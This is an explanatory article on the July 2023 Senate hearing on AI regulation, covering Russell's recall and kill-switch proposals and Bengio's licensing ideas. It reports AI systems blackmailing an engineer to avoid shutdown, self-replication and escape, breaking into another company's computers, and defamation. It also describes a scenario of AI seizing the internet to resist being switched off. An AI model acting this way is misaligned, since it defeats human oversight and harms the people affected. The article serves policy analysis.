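# The July 2023 Senate testimony on licensing AI developers and removing unsafe systems from the market

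## The July 2023 hearing and what led to it

On 25 July 2023, a United States Senate subcommittee heard testimony from three artificial intelligence (AI) specialists on how federal law should govern the technology. The witnesses were Stuart Russell, a professor of computer science at the University of California, Berkeley; Yoshua Bengio, a professor at the Université de Montréal and a pioneer of the neural networks behind current AI; and Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. The official transcript is the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.: Principles for Regulation* (2024). All three witnesses asked for binding rules. Russell supported licences for AI developers and a new national agency. He also asked that systems that broke certain rules be removed from the market, whether or not their makers agreed. The subcommittee's two leaders published a licensing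 framework that September, but Congress has not passed a licensing law since.

The senators' interest in the subject was recent. In November 2022 the San Francisco company OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot that writes fluent answers to typed questions. It runs on a large language model, a program that learns to produce text by training on enormous amounts of it. Concern began with teachers worried about homework. By May 2023, Fortune (2023) reported, it had spread to misinformation, copyright and jobs, and federal agencies were promising to act against AI products that broke existing civil rights and consumer protection laws. Congress, however, showed no immediate sign of writing sweeping new rules like those European lawmakers were preparing.

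### The May hearing and Altman's request

In 2023, Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat from Connecticut, chaired the Senate Judiciary Committee's Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, and the Law. Josh Hawley, a Republican from Missouri, led the minority party's side as ranking member. Both had handled consumer cases as attorneys general of their states. Blumenthal opened the subcommittee's 16 May hearing with a recording of what sounded like his own voice. Software trained on his Senate speeches had cloned the voice, and ChatGPT had written the words. The hearing was to be the first in a series "intended to write the rules of AI".

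Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, suggested in his opening statement that day that the government consider licensing and testing requirements for AI models above a threshold of capabilities, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's transcript, *Oversight of A.I.: Rules for Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Later, Senator John Kennedy of Louisiana asked each witness for two or three specific reforms. Altman proposed a new agency that would license any effort above a certain scale of capabilities and could take the licence away. Models would have to pass tests for dangerous capabilities before deployment, such as the ability to copy themselves and escape from their developer's computers. Independent experts would then audit models against those standards.

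Altman told Senator Jon Ossoff of Georgia that the easiest way to set the licensing threshold would be by the amount of computation that goes into a model, with a figure that could change as algorithms improved. He preferred a threshold based on what a model can do, and suggested two possible criteria off the cuff: the ability to change a person's beliefs or behaviour, and the ability to help create novel biological agents. Smaller companies, open-source projects and independent researchers would work under lighter rules. He told Senator Mazie Hirono of Hawaii that he did not want licensing for the models of 2023, only for those that might come later as the field approached artificial general intelligence, meaning machines that match people across the whole range of mental work.

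Many at the hearing agreed. Senator Richard Durbin, who chaired the full Judiciary Committee, could not recall large companies ever coming to the Senate to plead for regulation. Senator Lindsey Graham, a South Carolina Republican, thought the simplest and most effective remedy was an agency that could issue and withdraw licences, and Gary Marcus, a psychologist and AI critic from New York University, said that he "absolutely" agreed. The third witness, Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer, instead wanted existing regulators to enforce rules for particular uses of AI. She conceded only that some tools might need a licence, though under later questioning from Senator Cory Booker she allowed that a specialised agency could have a place. Hirono said that she could not picture a licensing scheme wide enough for so vast a field. Hawley asked, "Why don't we just let people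 sue you?" In his experience, agencies usually end up under the control of the industries they are supposed to watch, a failure known as regulatory capture.

### The legal tools under discussion

Licences and lawsuits are two of a handful of instruments that come up often in debates over AI law. Most are familiar from other industries.

| Term | Meaning | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|
| Licensing | A company may not develop or deploy certain AI systems without government permission, which the government can refuse or revoke | Nobody may build a nuclear power plant without a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission |
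| Registration | A company must tell the government that a system, training run or computing facility exists, but needs no permission | A land registry records who owns a house and has no say in who buys it |
| Approval before release | A system must pass tests or a review before anyone may deploy or sell it | The Food and Drug Administration reviews a new medicine before it goes on sale |
| Removal from the market (recall) | A company must withdraw a deployed system that has broken a rule | A carmaker has to call back cars with faulty brakes |
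| Third-party audit | A body independent of the developer examines the system or the developer | Outside accountants check a company's published figures |
| Private right of action | Individuals can sue a company for breaking a law, without waiting for a government agency | Someone who falls from a badly made ladder takes the manufacturer to court |
| Section 230 | An existing US provision that shields online services from most liability for what their users post | The owner of a billboard does not answer for a slander that a customer puts on it |

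In May, Graham made the comparisons to a nuclear plant, a ladder and a billboard, and Marcus proposed the Food and Drug Administration as a model. A company may need a licence before it has built anything, while approval before release concerns a finished system. A law may require both, as Altman's plan did. Registration is by far the weakest duty in the table, because the government learns only that a system exists and can't act on that information unless another rule gives it the power.

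Marcus objected to Hawley's idea because recalls and lawsuits happen only after a product is in use, litigation can take a decade or more, and the law has gaps on AI. Hawley replied that the threat of a lawsuit alone is powerful, and wondered how IBM would like to be sued for $100 billion. Marcus was talking about how long a victim waits for a remedy, while Hawley was talking about what a company does beforehand when it fears a ruinous judgment.

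Section 230 is the exception because it protects companies. Several senators regarded it as the great mistake of the social media years and did not want it to protect AI companies too. Altman said that OpenAI was not claiming its protection. Marcus distinguished reproducing other people's content from generating new content, as a chatbot does, but warned that nobody had settled whether the provision applied. Blumenthal and Hawley tried to settle the question with the No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act, which they introduced a few weeks before the July hearing. Hawley said its purpose was to guarantee Americans their day in court against any company that develops or deploys AI.

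### The White House commitments

The executive branch acted before Congress did. On Friday 21 July, President Biden met representatives of seven companies at the White House: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (White House, 2023) lists eight promises. The companies would test their systems before release, partly with independent experts, and share information about risks with one another, governments and researchers. They would protect their unreleased model weights (the numbers a model learns in training, and the most valuable thing to steal) and make it easier for outsiders to find and report weaknesses. They would also develop watermarks or similar marks for AI-generated content, publish what their systems can and cannot do, study AI's possible harms to society, and build systems to help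 with problems such as cancer and climate change.

The text sets no penalty for breaking a promise and no standard for how thorough a test must be. At the hearing four days later, Blumenthal thanked the President for acting but called the commitments "unspecific and unenforceable". He compared how two companies had tested whether their models could help someone make a biological weapon. Anthropic had spent months working with biosecurity experts, while another company, as he recalled from a conversation with Amodei, had basically used graduate students. Both companies could say they had tested their models. Bengio similarly told the subcommittee that the seven companies probably had different ideas of what counts as a dangerous system. Blumenthal also concluded that if the companies would accept such goals voluntarily, the goals were achievable and would not stifle innovation.

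The administration said in July that it was preparing an executive order and would pursue bipartisan legislation, and it did not present the promises as a substitute for law. When eight more companies signed up in September, the White House described the commitments as a "bridge to government action" in *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). Apple joined in July 2024, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions and Receives Additional Major Voluntary Commitment* (2024), which brought the number of companies to sixteen.

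### From testimony to law

A national licensing scheme needs an act of Congress. Witnesses at a hearing speak under oath, so a deliberate lie can be a crime, but their recommendations bind nobody, and senators may adopt, rewrite or ignore them. When Altman hesitated in May to name the capabilities that should trigger a licence, Senator Ossoff reassured him, "You're not making law," and said he was only being asked for an opinion.

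After a senator introduces a bill, it goes to a committee, which can hold hearings, amend the text and vote on whether to send it to the full Senate. Most bills never leave committee. The majority leader largely decides which of the remaining bills the Senate debates. Opponents can usually delay a bill until 60 of the 100 senators vote to end debate, after which a simple majority can pass it. The House of Representatives must pass the identical text. The President then signs the bill or vetoes it, and two-thirds of each chamber can override a veto. A bill that hasn't completed this process when the two-year Congress ends expires, and its sponsors must reintroduce it in the next Congress.

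Remarks from both hearings show how far apart these steps can be. In May, Durbin reported with some pride that his committee had just unanimously approved four bills on the online abuse of children, an issue that had waited almost two decades. That approval only moved the bills out of committee. In July, Hawley complained that there was plenty of talk in the Senate about the big technology companies but "absolutely zero movement" towards putting serious legislation on the floor.

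### The hearing of 25 July

Blumenthal wanted the July session to move from general principles to "real laws, enforceable laws", and he invited witnesses from both industry and academia. Amodei ran one of the seven companies that had been at the White House the previous Friday. Bengio, an academic who founded the Mila research institute in Montreal, had recently shortened his estimate of how long machines would take to reach human-level intelligence, from decades or centuries to between a few years and a few decades.

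Russell directs the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley and was the only witness from that research programme. The programme addresses a flaw in the usual way of building AI, in which engineers give a machine a fixed objective to pursue. If the objective is slightly wrong, a more capable machine does more damage. Russell gave the senators the example of social media, where algorithms trained to maximise clicks learned to manipulate users. His 2019 book *Human Compatible* proposes building machines that are uncertain about what people want and have to learn it from their behaviour. Such a machine has reason to ask before it acts and to let itself be switched off, because a person reaching for the switch is evidence that it has misjudged their wishes. The programme eventually aims to prove mathematically that its machines are safe, whereas today's developers can offer only their best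 efforts. Russell told the subcommittee that the problem was still unsolved, and that nobody even knows what objectives large language models have.

Before the three witnesses spoke, Blumenthal listed the standards on which he saw bipartisan agreement forming. The first was licensing for companies "engaged in high-risk AI development". The second was testing and auditing by independent third parties or, preferably, by the new body he hoped Congress would create. The third was legal limits on certain uses of AI in elections and nuclear warfare. The last was transparency, which included watermarks and labels, disclosure whenever AI is in use, and access to data for researchers. Separately, he said he had come to favour a regulatory agency that would write rules and fund research into countermeasures.

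Blumenthal claimed there was consensus, but Hawley's opening statement, which followed, only partly supports this. Hawley praised Blumenthal's work and was just as impatient for legislation. But he listed workers, children, consumers and national security as his priorities, spoke at length about the right to sue, and did not mention licences. As of 25 July, the two men firmly agreed on liability but had not yet shown that they agreed on licensing.

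Although Blumenthal had read the witnesses' written statements before he drew up his list, licensing had come up in the Senate earlier. Altman had asked for licences in front of the same subcommittee ten weeks before the hearing, and Graham had immediately taken up the idea. Russell named licensing, third-party testing, a national agency and an international coordinating body as ideas that the committee had already discussed, and said he supported them all.

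Russell's own contribution was to propose making removal compulsory. In May, Marcus had already asked for a monitoring agency "with authority to call things back", but he would have let the agency decide when to use that power. He was thinking of cases like Sydney, a Microsoft chatbot that advised a journalist to get a divorce. Earlier chatbots had disappeared after causing trouble, he said, but Microsoft kept Sydney on the market, and no one could make it do otherwise. Under Russell's rule, systems that did specified things, from defaming real people to helping terrorists build biological weapons, "must be recalled from the market".

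## Stuart Russell's proposal to remove unsafe systems from the market

Russell devoted one sentence of his opening statement to compulsory recalls. He explained his reasoning at much greater length in writing, in *Stuart Russell Testifies on AI Regulation at U.S. Senate Hearing* (Russell, 2023).

### Why Russell wanted a list of forbidden behaviours

Russell began with how governments regulate other risky products, giving nuclear power, aviation, medicines and sandwiches as examples. Food safety experts had assured him that sandwiches face far more regulations than AI systems do. In each case, the provider must show that the product meets specified safety criteria before anyone may deploy or sell it. The manufacturer of a new aircraft, for example, has to show that it is fit to fly, and a regulator can keep it on the ground without proving that it will crash. Russell accepted that providers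 who couldn't meet this requirement would be unable to deploy or sell their products.

Applying this principle to AI requires safety criteria, and Russell conceded that the most important one does not exist. His greatest fear was that people might lose control of systems more capable than themselves, possibly leading to human extinction. But nobody knows how to write a rule that would prohibit exactly the systems that carry this risk, or how to identify the earlier systems that would lead to them if developed further.

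Regulators can sometimes avoid this problem by approving a design. A company building a standard nuclear reactor, for example, follows an accepted template, and engineers can reasonably guarantee its safety properties. AI has no such template. Developers produce a large language model by making quintillions of small adjustments to billions or trillions of numbers, and no one can tell from the finished numbers why the model gives one answer and not another. They then train it further to behave better. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rank possible answers and the model learns to favour the kind they prefer. In Anthropic's variant, constitutional AI, the model ranks its own answers against written principles. Russell called both methods "highly porous" and wrote that, if they were reactors, they would leak radioactivity continuously and explode frequently.

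Ordinary testing does not make up for this lack of understanding, because a system can look superhuman until someone tries something it cannot handle. Russell's research group had studied programs that play the board game Go and were rated more than 1,000 points above the best human player. An average player could beat them with an unusual but legal style of play that would have given a human opponent no trouble.

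Russell argued that people can already write down a set of things that no deployed AI system may do. We can know that a system should not break into a hospital's computers without knowing what makes a system safe in general. He called these requirements necessary but not sufficient for safety, so a system could satisfy all of them and still do great harm. For example, no single conversation would break a rule on his list in a scenario he worried about elsewhere in the testimony, where chatbots with hundreds of millions of daily users might gradually make the public more hostile towards China and so raise the risk of nuclear war.

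Under Russell's proposal, companies could not deploy a system unless it satisfied the list, and any system that later broke a rule would have to leave the market. He explained only the withdrawal in detail. He supported third-party testing but did not describe a test that a company could run before release to show that its chatbot would never defame anyone. As he described it, the scheme would mostly take effect after a violation, which is weaker protection than airline passengers get.

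### The behaviours on the list

Russell's written and spoken lists overlap but do not match exactly. The spoken version is in the Senate Judiciary Committee's transcript.

| Behaviour or demand | Written testimony | Spoken testimony |
|---|---|---|
| Copying itself | Unacceptable, so the system must leave the market; also triggers the termination mechanism | Triggers a "kill switch" |
| Breaking into other computers | Unacceptable, so the system must leave the market | Triggers a "kill switch" |
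| Helping to make weapons | Systems that give guidance on biological or chemical weapons cannot stay on the market | Recall for helping terrorists build biological weapons |
| Defaming real people | Unacceptable, so the system must leave the market | Recall |
| Revealing secrets from training data | A possible further rule | Not on the list |
| Concealing that it is a machine | People have an absolute right to know | People have an absolute right to know |
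| Deciding to kill people | Many AI researchers favour a ban, which would include civilian devices | No such algorithms, particularly with nuclear weapons |

A self-replicating system is harder to shut down because someone must find every copy as well as switch off the original. Russell proposed the ban on weapons advice in response to recent experiments. He cited researchers who had used a drug-discovery model to design toxic molecules instead. In under six hours, it generated forty thousand molecules that they predicted would be more toxic than publicly known chemical warfare agents. In an exercise with students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, chatbots suggested four potential pandemic pathogens in an hour.

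The possible rule on secrets concerns confidential material that accidentally ends up in a model's training data. Russell raised a related problem when Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee asked him about privacy. A business that uses a chatbot for internal work has to enter proprietary information, and if the developer trains the next version on those conversations, a competitor could get the information by asking the chatbot. He wanted chatbots to come with a guarantee that they forget each conversation.

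In his written testimony, Russell made behaviours such as self-copying and defamation grounds for withdrawing a system from the market, and added the switch-off as a further duty. Someone who heard only the speech might think he wanted different responses, with self-copying systems switched off and defamatory ones recalled. The speech exists in two versions. *AI Regulation*, the text on his research centre's website, has "removed from the market" where the official transcript has "recalled". It also leaves licensing out of the ideas he supports, but this is not evidence that he had doubts, since he called licensing a prerequisite for effective regulation in his written testimony.

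Russell did not tie the last two demands in the table to recalls. He wanted people to have an absolute right to know whether they are dealing with a person or a machine. The proposed ban on algorithms that decide to kill came out of a debate about military weapons, which fall outside the subcommittee's jurisdiction, so he gave the civilian example of a door camera with a gun attached to deter intruders. He suggested that the simplest rule would be to bar computers from controlling any device designed to injure people. He thought a general ban on autonomous weapons would be politically difficult, but saw a good opportunity to keep AI out of nuclear launch decisions, since the United States and China had both already said that it should have no part in them.

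### Licences, an agency and incident reports

A government cannot withdraw a product without knowing that it exists and who supplies it. Russell wanted the government to license companies that provide AI and to register their computing hardware, software systems and possibly large training runs. He did not expect this to be burdensome, noting that a new restaurant in the United States needs about ten permits and that about 50,000 restaurants open every year.

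The comparison makes a licence sound like a routine permit that almost any competent applicant gets. Russell's other comparisons, with nuclear power and aviation, suggest a licence that is much harder to get. He did not say which kind he meant, what a company would have to show to receive a licence, or what would cause it to lose one. Altman had been more specific in May, when he proposed a capability threshold and tests. Russell's detailed demands concerned how systems behave once in use.

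Russell wanted a new agency for four reasons. It would bring expertise into the federal government. It could write and revise rules without waiting for Congress, which mattered because the technology was changing quickly. The European Union, for example, had needed a whole new section of its AI Act for large language models because legislators had not been thinking about them during drafting. A single agency could represent the United States in international talks more easily than a collection of committees could. And if AI became a large part of the economy, the country would eventually need an agency anyway. When Hawley asked each witness for one or two things that Congress should do at once, Russell chose the agency and the removal rule.

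An agency can act on a violation only if it hears about it. Blumenthal pointed out that the Federal Aviation Administration collects reports of accidents and incidents, while an AI company that discovers something alarming in its own product has no duty to tell anyone. All three witnesses nodded when he asked whether they would favour such a duty. Russell added that a reporting step has to come before an involuntary recall. A chatbot's dangerous answer is harder to detect than a faulty brake, which leaves a wrecked car behind, because the answer may appear on one screen and then vanish. Russell did not discuss the fact that a company has a reason not to look for violations if reporting one means losing its product.

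Russell recognised that rules achieve little without enforcement. Companies may not legally make automated calls to people on the federal Do Not Call list, but he estimated that they do so hundreds of billions of times a year, perhaps a trillion, with hardly any consequences. In writing, he allowed for fines in addition to removal from the market but suggested no amount.

### The termination mechanism

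In his written testimony, Russell defined the "kill switch" more fully and called it a termination obligation. He took the idea from guidelines published in 2018 by the Center for AI and Digital Policy, a research and advocacy group. A provider would have to build in a mechanism that can stop a system, be able to demonstrate that it works, and use it when certain conditions arise, such as the system copying itself. The mechanism would also have to stop any copies the system has made and any other active programs it has created.

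A company that recalls a chatbot stops offering it to the public, though it may keep the model running in its own laboratory for repairs. Terminating the system means stopping it wherever it is running, including on other people's computers. That is much harder, because a copy on someone else's computer may have no connection to the company that made the original. Russell did not explain how the mechanism would reach such a copy.

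### Hardware that runs only safe software

Licences, recalls and termination duties affect companies that obey the law. Russell also worried about people who would deliberately run dangerous AI for their own ends, and he thought policing the spread of software was essentially impossible. Chips are easier to control because only a few companies can make advanced ones, in factories that cost tens of billions of dollars. He therefore proposed designing hardware that will not run unsafe programs.

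Today's computers run almost any program that hasn't been identified as malicious. Russell wanted to replace them with machines that run only programs known to be safe. At first, these machines could run a program only if an authorised producer had digitally signed it, much as many web browsers already check signatures. A signature proves who made a program but not that it is safe, and somebody still has to decide which producers to authorise.

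Russell preferred a method called proof-carrying code, which the computer scientist George Necula described in 1997. A program comes with a mathematical proof that it follows a particular rule, for instance that it never accesses another program's memory. The computer checks the proof before running the program, so the user does not need to trust the program's author. Finding a proof can be very difficult, but checking one is quick, just as checking a finished sudoku is much faster than solving it.

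Russell liked this approach partly because it would not need "cumbersome and potentially restrictive licensing authorities", although he supported licensing. But a proof has to establish an exactly defined property, such as "never touches another program's memory", and nobody has an equally exact definition of "never helps anyone build a biological weapon". Russell had already conceded that no one could write down a criterion for the most dangerous systems, which led him to propose a list, and proof-carrying code has the same problem. He admitted that changing the world's computers would be a huge effort for governments, industry and users, and suggested that software companies could speed it up by releasing new versions that run only on the new machines.

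### What a recall would make companies do

In the near term, Russell was relying on companies' fear of losing money. At the hearing he estimated that investors were putting roughly $10 billion a month into start-ups that aimed to build artificial general intelligence, about ten times what the National Science Foundation had for all the sciences it supports. No government agency could match that, so enough money for safety research would have to come from the companies themselves.

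Russell argued that recalls would bring this about. Under his proposal, a company whose system breaks a rule would lose the right to sell it "until the company can demonstrate that it will never do that again". Unlike a fine, which a company can pay and then carry on as before, a recall would stop its income from the product, possibly for long enough to put it out of business. To avoid that, the company would have to learn how its system works well enough to prevent the fault. If it couldn't, it would have to redesign the system so that it did understand it. Russell called this "basic common sense".

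He expected developers to object that they could not prevent these behaviours, because language models have no notion of truth and are only trying to help. "This is no excuse," he told the senators. By his reasoning, the difficulty supports the rule, because companies will not pay for difficult research while they can sell their products without it. He also rejected the idea that safety and innovation conflict, since an AI system that harms people "is simply not good AI".

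The argument assumes that companies believe the government would take a popular product off the market, and that the research can succeed before they run out of money. Russell offered no evidence for either assumption at the hearing, though there is some evidence from other industries on whether the threat of removal improves safety.

### The case of a mayor and a bribe

ChatGPT invented a bribery conviction for an Australian mayor. Russell cited this and two other false accusations, one of sexual harassment against an American law professor and one of embezzlement against a radio host, who was suing OpenAI. Suppose that Russell's rule is in force and a chatbot falsely tells one user that a named American mayor was convicted of paying bribes.

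Defamation is on the list, so the rule applies, and the company cannot use its model's inability to distinguish true statements from false ones as a defence. The agency then has to find out what happened. Russell wanted a report to come before any recall but did not say who must make it or how quickly. The company may not know that anything is wrong, because the answer appeared in a private conversation and looks like thousands of accurate ones. At the hearing, Russell mentioned a proposal for developers to keep an encrypted record of everything their models produce. The record was meant to help websites recognise machine-written text, but it could also show whether the chatbot made the accusation.

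Someone must then decide that the answer was defamatory. Courts usually do this, and they do it slowly, because defamation requires more than a false statement. Russell wanted withdrawal to be immediate, which suggests that the agency would decide, but he never said so. He also didn't say whether the company could appeal, or whether its product would stay on sale during an appeal.

Russell wrote that a system that "exhibits unacceptable behavior" should be withdrawn. Read literally, this means that a single false sentence about one mayor would be enough to withdraw the chatbot from every user. He may have intended a less drastic standard, such as a repeated pattern or a failure to correct the fault after a warning, but his proposal did not include any such condition.

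It is also unclear what the company would have to withdraw. A company that runs the chatbot on its own computers can switch it off in minutes. But other businesses may have built products on the same underlying model, and Russell did not say whether those would have to be withdrawn too. If the developer has published the model's parameters, thousands of people may have their own copies that the developer cannot retrieve. The termination mechanism wouldn't help, since it covers copies that the system itself has made, and Russell did not name false accusations as a trigger. He did tell the senators that it should be possible to trace a harmful output to the model that produced it, and then to the model's source.

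Finally, to put the chatbot back on the market, the company has to demonstrate that it will never "do that" again. How hard this is depends on what "that" means. If it means accusing this particular mayor, the company could use a filter that blocks his name, and it would learn nothing about how its model works. But no developer of a large language model could have demonstrated in 2023 that its model would never defame anyone. Russell's incentive argument holds only under this wider meaning, which would probably keep the chatbot off the market until the company had built a quite different one.

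The word "never" sets a demanding standard. A chatbot that gave a billion answers a day and broke a rule once in every ten million would commit 100 violations a day, or more than 36,000 a year. A standard that tolerated rare mistakes might well allow this chatbot, but one that tolerated none would remove it from the market on its first day.

To get down to one violation a year, the company would need a rate of one in 365 billion, which testing could hardly confirm. If a system passes a number of independent tests without a failure, statisticians can be 95 per cent confident that its true failure rate is below about three divided by that number. Thirty million clean answers would therefore support a claim of less than one violation in ten million. A claim of less than one in 365 billion would need more than a trillion clean answers, equal to three years of the chatbot's entire traffic. The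 test questions would also have to resemble real users' questions, including those from users trying to make the chatbot misbehave.

This is why Russell preferred mathematical guarantees. Yet nuclear power, his own example of a well-regulated industry, has a maximum accident rate rather than a requirement that accidents never happen. He recalled that designers once had to show that a major core accident would happen no more than once in 10,000 years, and that this later became a million years, then ten million. Russell did not suggest any rates for AI, but a law could similarly set a tolerable rate for each behaviour, perhaps zero for self-replication and something above zero for defamation.

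### How Russell has restated the idea

Since the hearing, Russell has kept the central idea but changed much of the rest. By 2025 he was calling the forbidden behaviours "behavioral red lines". That January, he told reporters at a financial forum in Hong Kong that general-purpose AI can go wrong in so many ways that nobody can easily write down what it means to be safe. He said people can write down what they definitely don't want it to do (Gu, 2025, *Behavioral red lines highlighted for AI safety*).

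Two months later Russell and eight other members of a World Economic Forum council developed the idea in the Forum's *AI red lines* (2025). They distinguished unacceptable uses of AI by people from unacceptable behaviours, which an AI system must avoid even when a person asks for them. For example, a law against using AI for certain kinds of video surveillance restricts people, while a rule that an AI assistant must never spy through someone's webcam, even to help with a legitimate request, restricts the system.

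They also said a good red line should prohibit behaviour that is well defined, measurable, obviously unacceptable and severely harmful, and should apply everywhere and at all times. Complying should be difficult enough to advance safety engineering, so adding a simple output filter, such as one that blocks a single mayor's name, would not be enough.

Their nine examples include the main behaviours from the 2023 testimony: self-replication, breaking into computers, advice on weapons of mass destruction and defamation. They also include posing as a human and physically attacking people (with a possible exception for authorised military uses), both of which Russell had treated separately in the Senate. Unauthorised surveillance, disclosure of private information and discrimination are new.

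They then admitted that several of the examples fail the tests they had set. Whether advice on weapons is effective depends on what the user intends and already knows. Defamation has grey areas, and its definition varies from country to country. Russell had given the senators these two examples when he proposed recalls. They raised no such objection to self-replication and breaking into computers, for which he had asked for a kill switch, and these look like better candidates for a strict rule.

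The article is more cautious than the testimony in other ways. It explicitly does not advocate any of the nine as regulation. It mentions licensing, certification, fines, liability and automatic shutdown, but not compulsory removal from the market. For certification, it suggests a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular setting. This would give companies a definite task before release, which the 2023 proposal did not.

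In September 2025 Russell signed the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* (2025), run by the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society. It urges governments to reach an international agreement on red lines, with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026. More than 300 prominent people have signed it, including Bengio. The organisers do not endorse any particular list of red lines, and they note that their explanations may not reflect every signatory's views. Their examples include self-replication and a requirement that people can always shut a system down, but not defamation.

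In one of these examples, the organisers also go further than Russell did in the Senate. They suggest prohibiting systems that are *capable* of copying themselves without human permission, whereas he would have removed a system that copied itself. The government could then act before anything went wrong, but only if it had reliable tests for the capability. For enforcement, the organisers imagine national regulators that license advanced systems and an international body that checks compliance. In a 2026 account, they reported contacts with diplomats from more than twenty countries and six workshops in five countries, but no agreement.

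During 2026 Russell put more weight on stopping dangerous systems before release. Gilman's *Waiting for the AI Chernobyl* recounts a conversation from that summer in which Russell said the White House had quietly begun to discuss regulation like the Food and Drug Administration's with the leading AI companies. He said such talks would have been unthinkable six months earlier. He also described how the Commerce Department had ordered Anthropic to suspend a new model three days after its release because of the hacking abilities it had shown in tests. The government lifted the restrictions a couple of weeks later. Russell's 2023 rule would have applied only after the model had broken into a computer system.

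In September 2026 Amodei called for the industry to slow down. Russell responded that this was like driving towards a cliff at 40 miles an hour instead of 60, according to NDTV's *On Risk From Superintelligence, Top AI Expert's Chimpanzee-Nukes Analogy*. He wanted a "barrier across the track" that a company could pass only by demonstrating that its system had the necessary safety properties, as makers of aircraft and medicines must. He thought Amodei was really asking for the same thing. For systems that people might lose control of, he now wanted "cast-iron guarantees" that nobody could build them, under minimum standards shared by the United States, China and other countries.

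In the same interview he said that OpenAI's systems had broken into the computers of another company, Hugging Face. Breaking into other computers was one of the behaviours on his 2023 list. But according to METR, an AI evaluation organisation that investigated the attack, it happened during a test of the systems' hacking skills. A recall would not have stopped a system that was still being tested, because recalls only remove products that are already on the market.

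Russell has also said more about why switching a system off may be difficult. The Hindustan Times' *AI that learns from humans is picking up our survival instinct* reports that he told an audience in India about experiments in which AI systems that expected an engineer to shut them down searched the engineer's email for wrongdoing and blackmailed him. He then imagined a government trying to take AI systems offline after they had disabled air traffic control for weeks. According to Mint's *AI could hold humanity hostage to survive*, he said the systems might respond by taking over the internet, and people could then stop them only by shutting down the networks on which the world's supply chains depend.

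In an interview for *TI pioneer*, published by Estonia's public broadcaster, ERR, Russell combined the termination mechanism with the hardware proposal. He argued that nobody can simply pull the plug on a clever AI system, so a working kill switch would need a cryptographic shutdown code that a misbehaving model could not crack, disable or leave out when it copied itself. Because nobody can stop models with published parameters from spreading, he said, manufacturers would have to build a safety lock into the chips.

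## Yoshua Bengio on licences and Dario Amodei on testing before release

Russell's removal rule would mostly apply to systems already in use. The other two witnesses' main safeguards would apply earlier. Bengio wanted the government to control who may work with powerful AI, and Amodei wanted it to test each new model before its public release.

### Four places where a government can act

In *Written Testimony of Professor Yoshua Bengio*, Bengio (2023) argued that an AI system can do major harm only if several conditions hold at once, so a government can reduce the risk by controlling any of them. He called these conditions choke points and sorted them into four groups.

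Access covers who can use or alter powerful systems and what duties they have. Bengio noted that very few people are allowed to fly a passenger jet or hold a national security clearance, and that they must first show skill and integrity.

An aligned AI system does what its operators intend and respects society's norms. Bengio compared giving a machine a goal to writing a contract. Nobody can anticipate every circumstance, so a contractor can follow the wording of a contract and still defeat its purpose. People usually close such loopholes after someone has exploited them. Bengio warned that if a powerful enough AI system exploited a loophole, the harm might be irreparable the first time.

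A system's intellectual power depends on its algorithms, computing resources and training data. Its scope of action is what it can affect, directly or through people. A system that controls weapons can do far more damage than one that controls a building's heating.

To control access, Bengio proposed licences for companies and for individuals working with highly capable systems. Licence holders would have to evaluate and reduce potential harms, follow set procedures and admit independent auditors. They would also have to document their safety analysis before training a model, before deploying it and during use. Only licensed organisations could obtain the source code or trained parameters of the most capable models. This is much closer to a pilot's licence than to the restaurant permits Russell had mentioned.

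Bengio wanted to limit AI systems' intellectual power by having companies register any system trained with more than a specified amount of computation. He wanted to limit their scope of action by controlling what highly capable systems can do through the internet or specialised tools. He recognised that licences could concentrate power in a few corporations, so he proposed binding a substantial fraction of the licensed organisations to spreading the benefits, through public funding or public-interest objectives.

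Bengio's demands on alignment were the strictest. He called for criminal law against developing systems with dangerous capabilities, and for a ban on powerful systems that are "not convincingly safe". He also wrote that none of the advanced systems of 2023 was demonstrably safe against loss of control. Taken literally, his ban would therefore have covered every existing system that counted as powerful. The plan's severity depends on which systems count as powerful and what evidence of safety would be convincing, and Bengio specified neither.

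The same uncertainty affects his proposal for strict requirements or bans on highly advanced systems built with methods that may give them goals of their own. His example was reinforcement learning, which includes the human-feedback training used for ChatGPT.

### One agency and several laboratories

Bengio accepted that ten agencies could each do something useful about AI. But, like Russell, he wanted a single agency that could speak for the country abroad and change its rules quickly, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's transcript. His model for such rules was Canada's proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, which set broad objectives in the law and left the details to regulations that officials could revise.

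He proposed an international treaty and a United Nations body like the International Atomic Energy Agency. National regulators would enforce minimum standards, and countries that complied would use trade barriers to pressure those that did not. He thought China should be the first country to approach about safety rules.

Because no regulation would be perfect, Bengio also wanted laboratories to develop defences against rogue AI, meaning systems that pursue harmful goals outside human control. The laboratories would bring together experts in AI, national security, and biological and chemical weapons. He thought they should be non-profit so that making money would not compete with protecting humanity.

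He wanted several such laboratories in different countries, partly because nobody yet knew which approach would work. He also feared that a democratic country might gain control of a superhuman AI and then stop being a democracy. If its allies had been doing the same research, they could still defend themselves. He suggested starting with the G7 or the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. The allies would keep some of their defensive research secret but share safety rules with the rest of the world.

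Bengio asked for at least as much money for safety as the world was spending to make AI more capable. On Russell's estimate of $10 billion a month in private investment, that would have meant at least $120 billion a year.

He also said that, by his calculations, the right regulatory measures could reduce the probability of a rogue AI by "maybe a factor of 100". He did not explain the calculation at the hearing, and the figure does not appear in his prepared statement. He also did not give a starting probability. A one-in-ten chance would fall to one in a thousand, which would still be alarming, while a chance of one in ten thousand would fall to one in a million.

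In the same answer, Bengio conceded that bad actors would not follow the rules, which limits the estimate. If 5 per cent of the original risk came from people whom no rule could affect, even perfect regulation of everyone else would leave that 5 per cent, so the total risk would fall by a factor of 20 at most. A reduction by a factor of 100 would require that share to be no more than 1 per cent. Access controls might bring it that low by keeping powerful models away from such people, but only if nobody stole or published the models.

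### Amodei's tests

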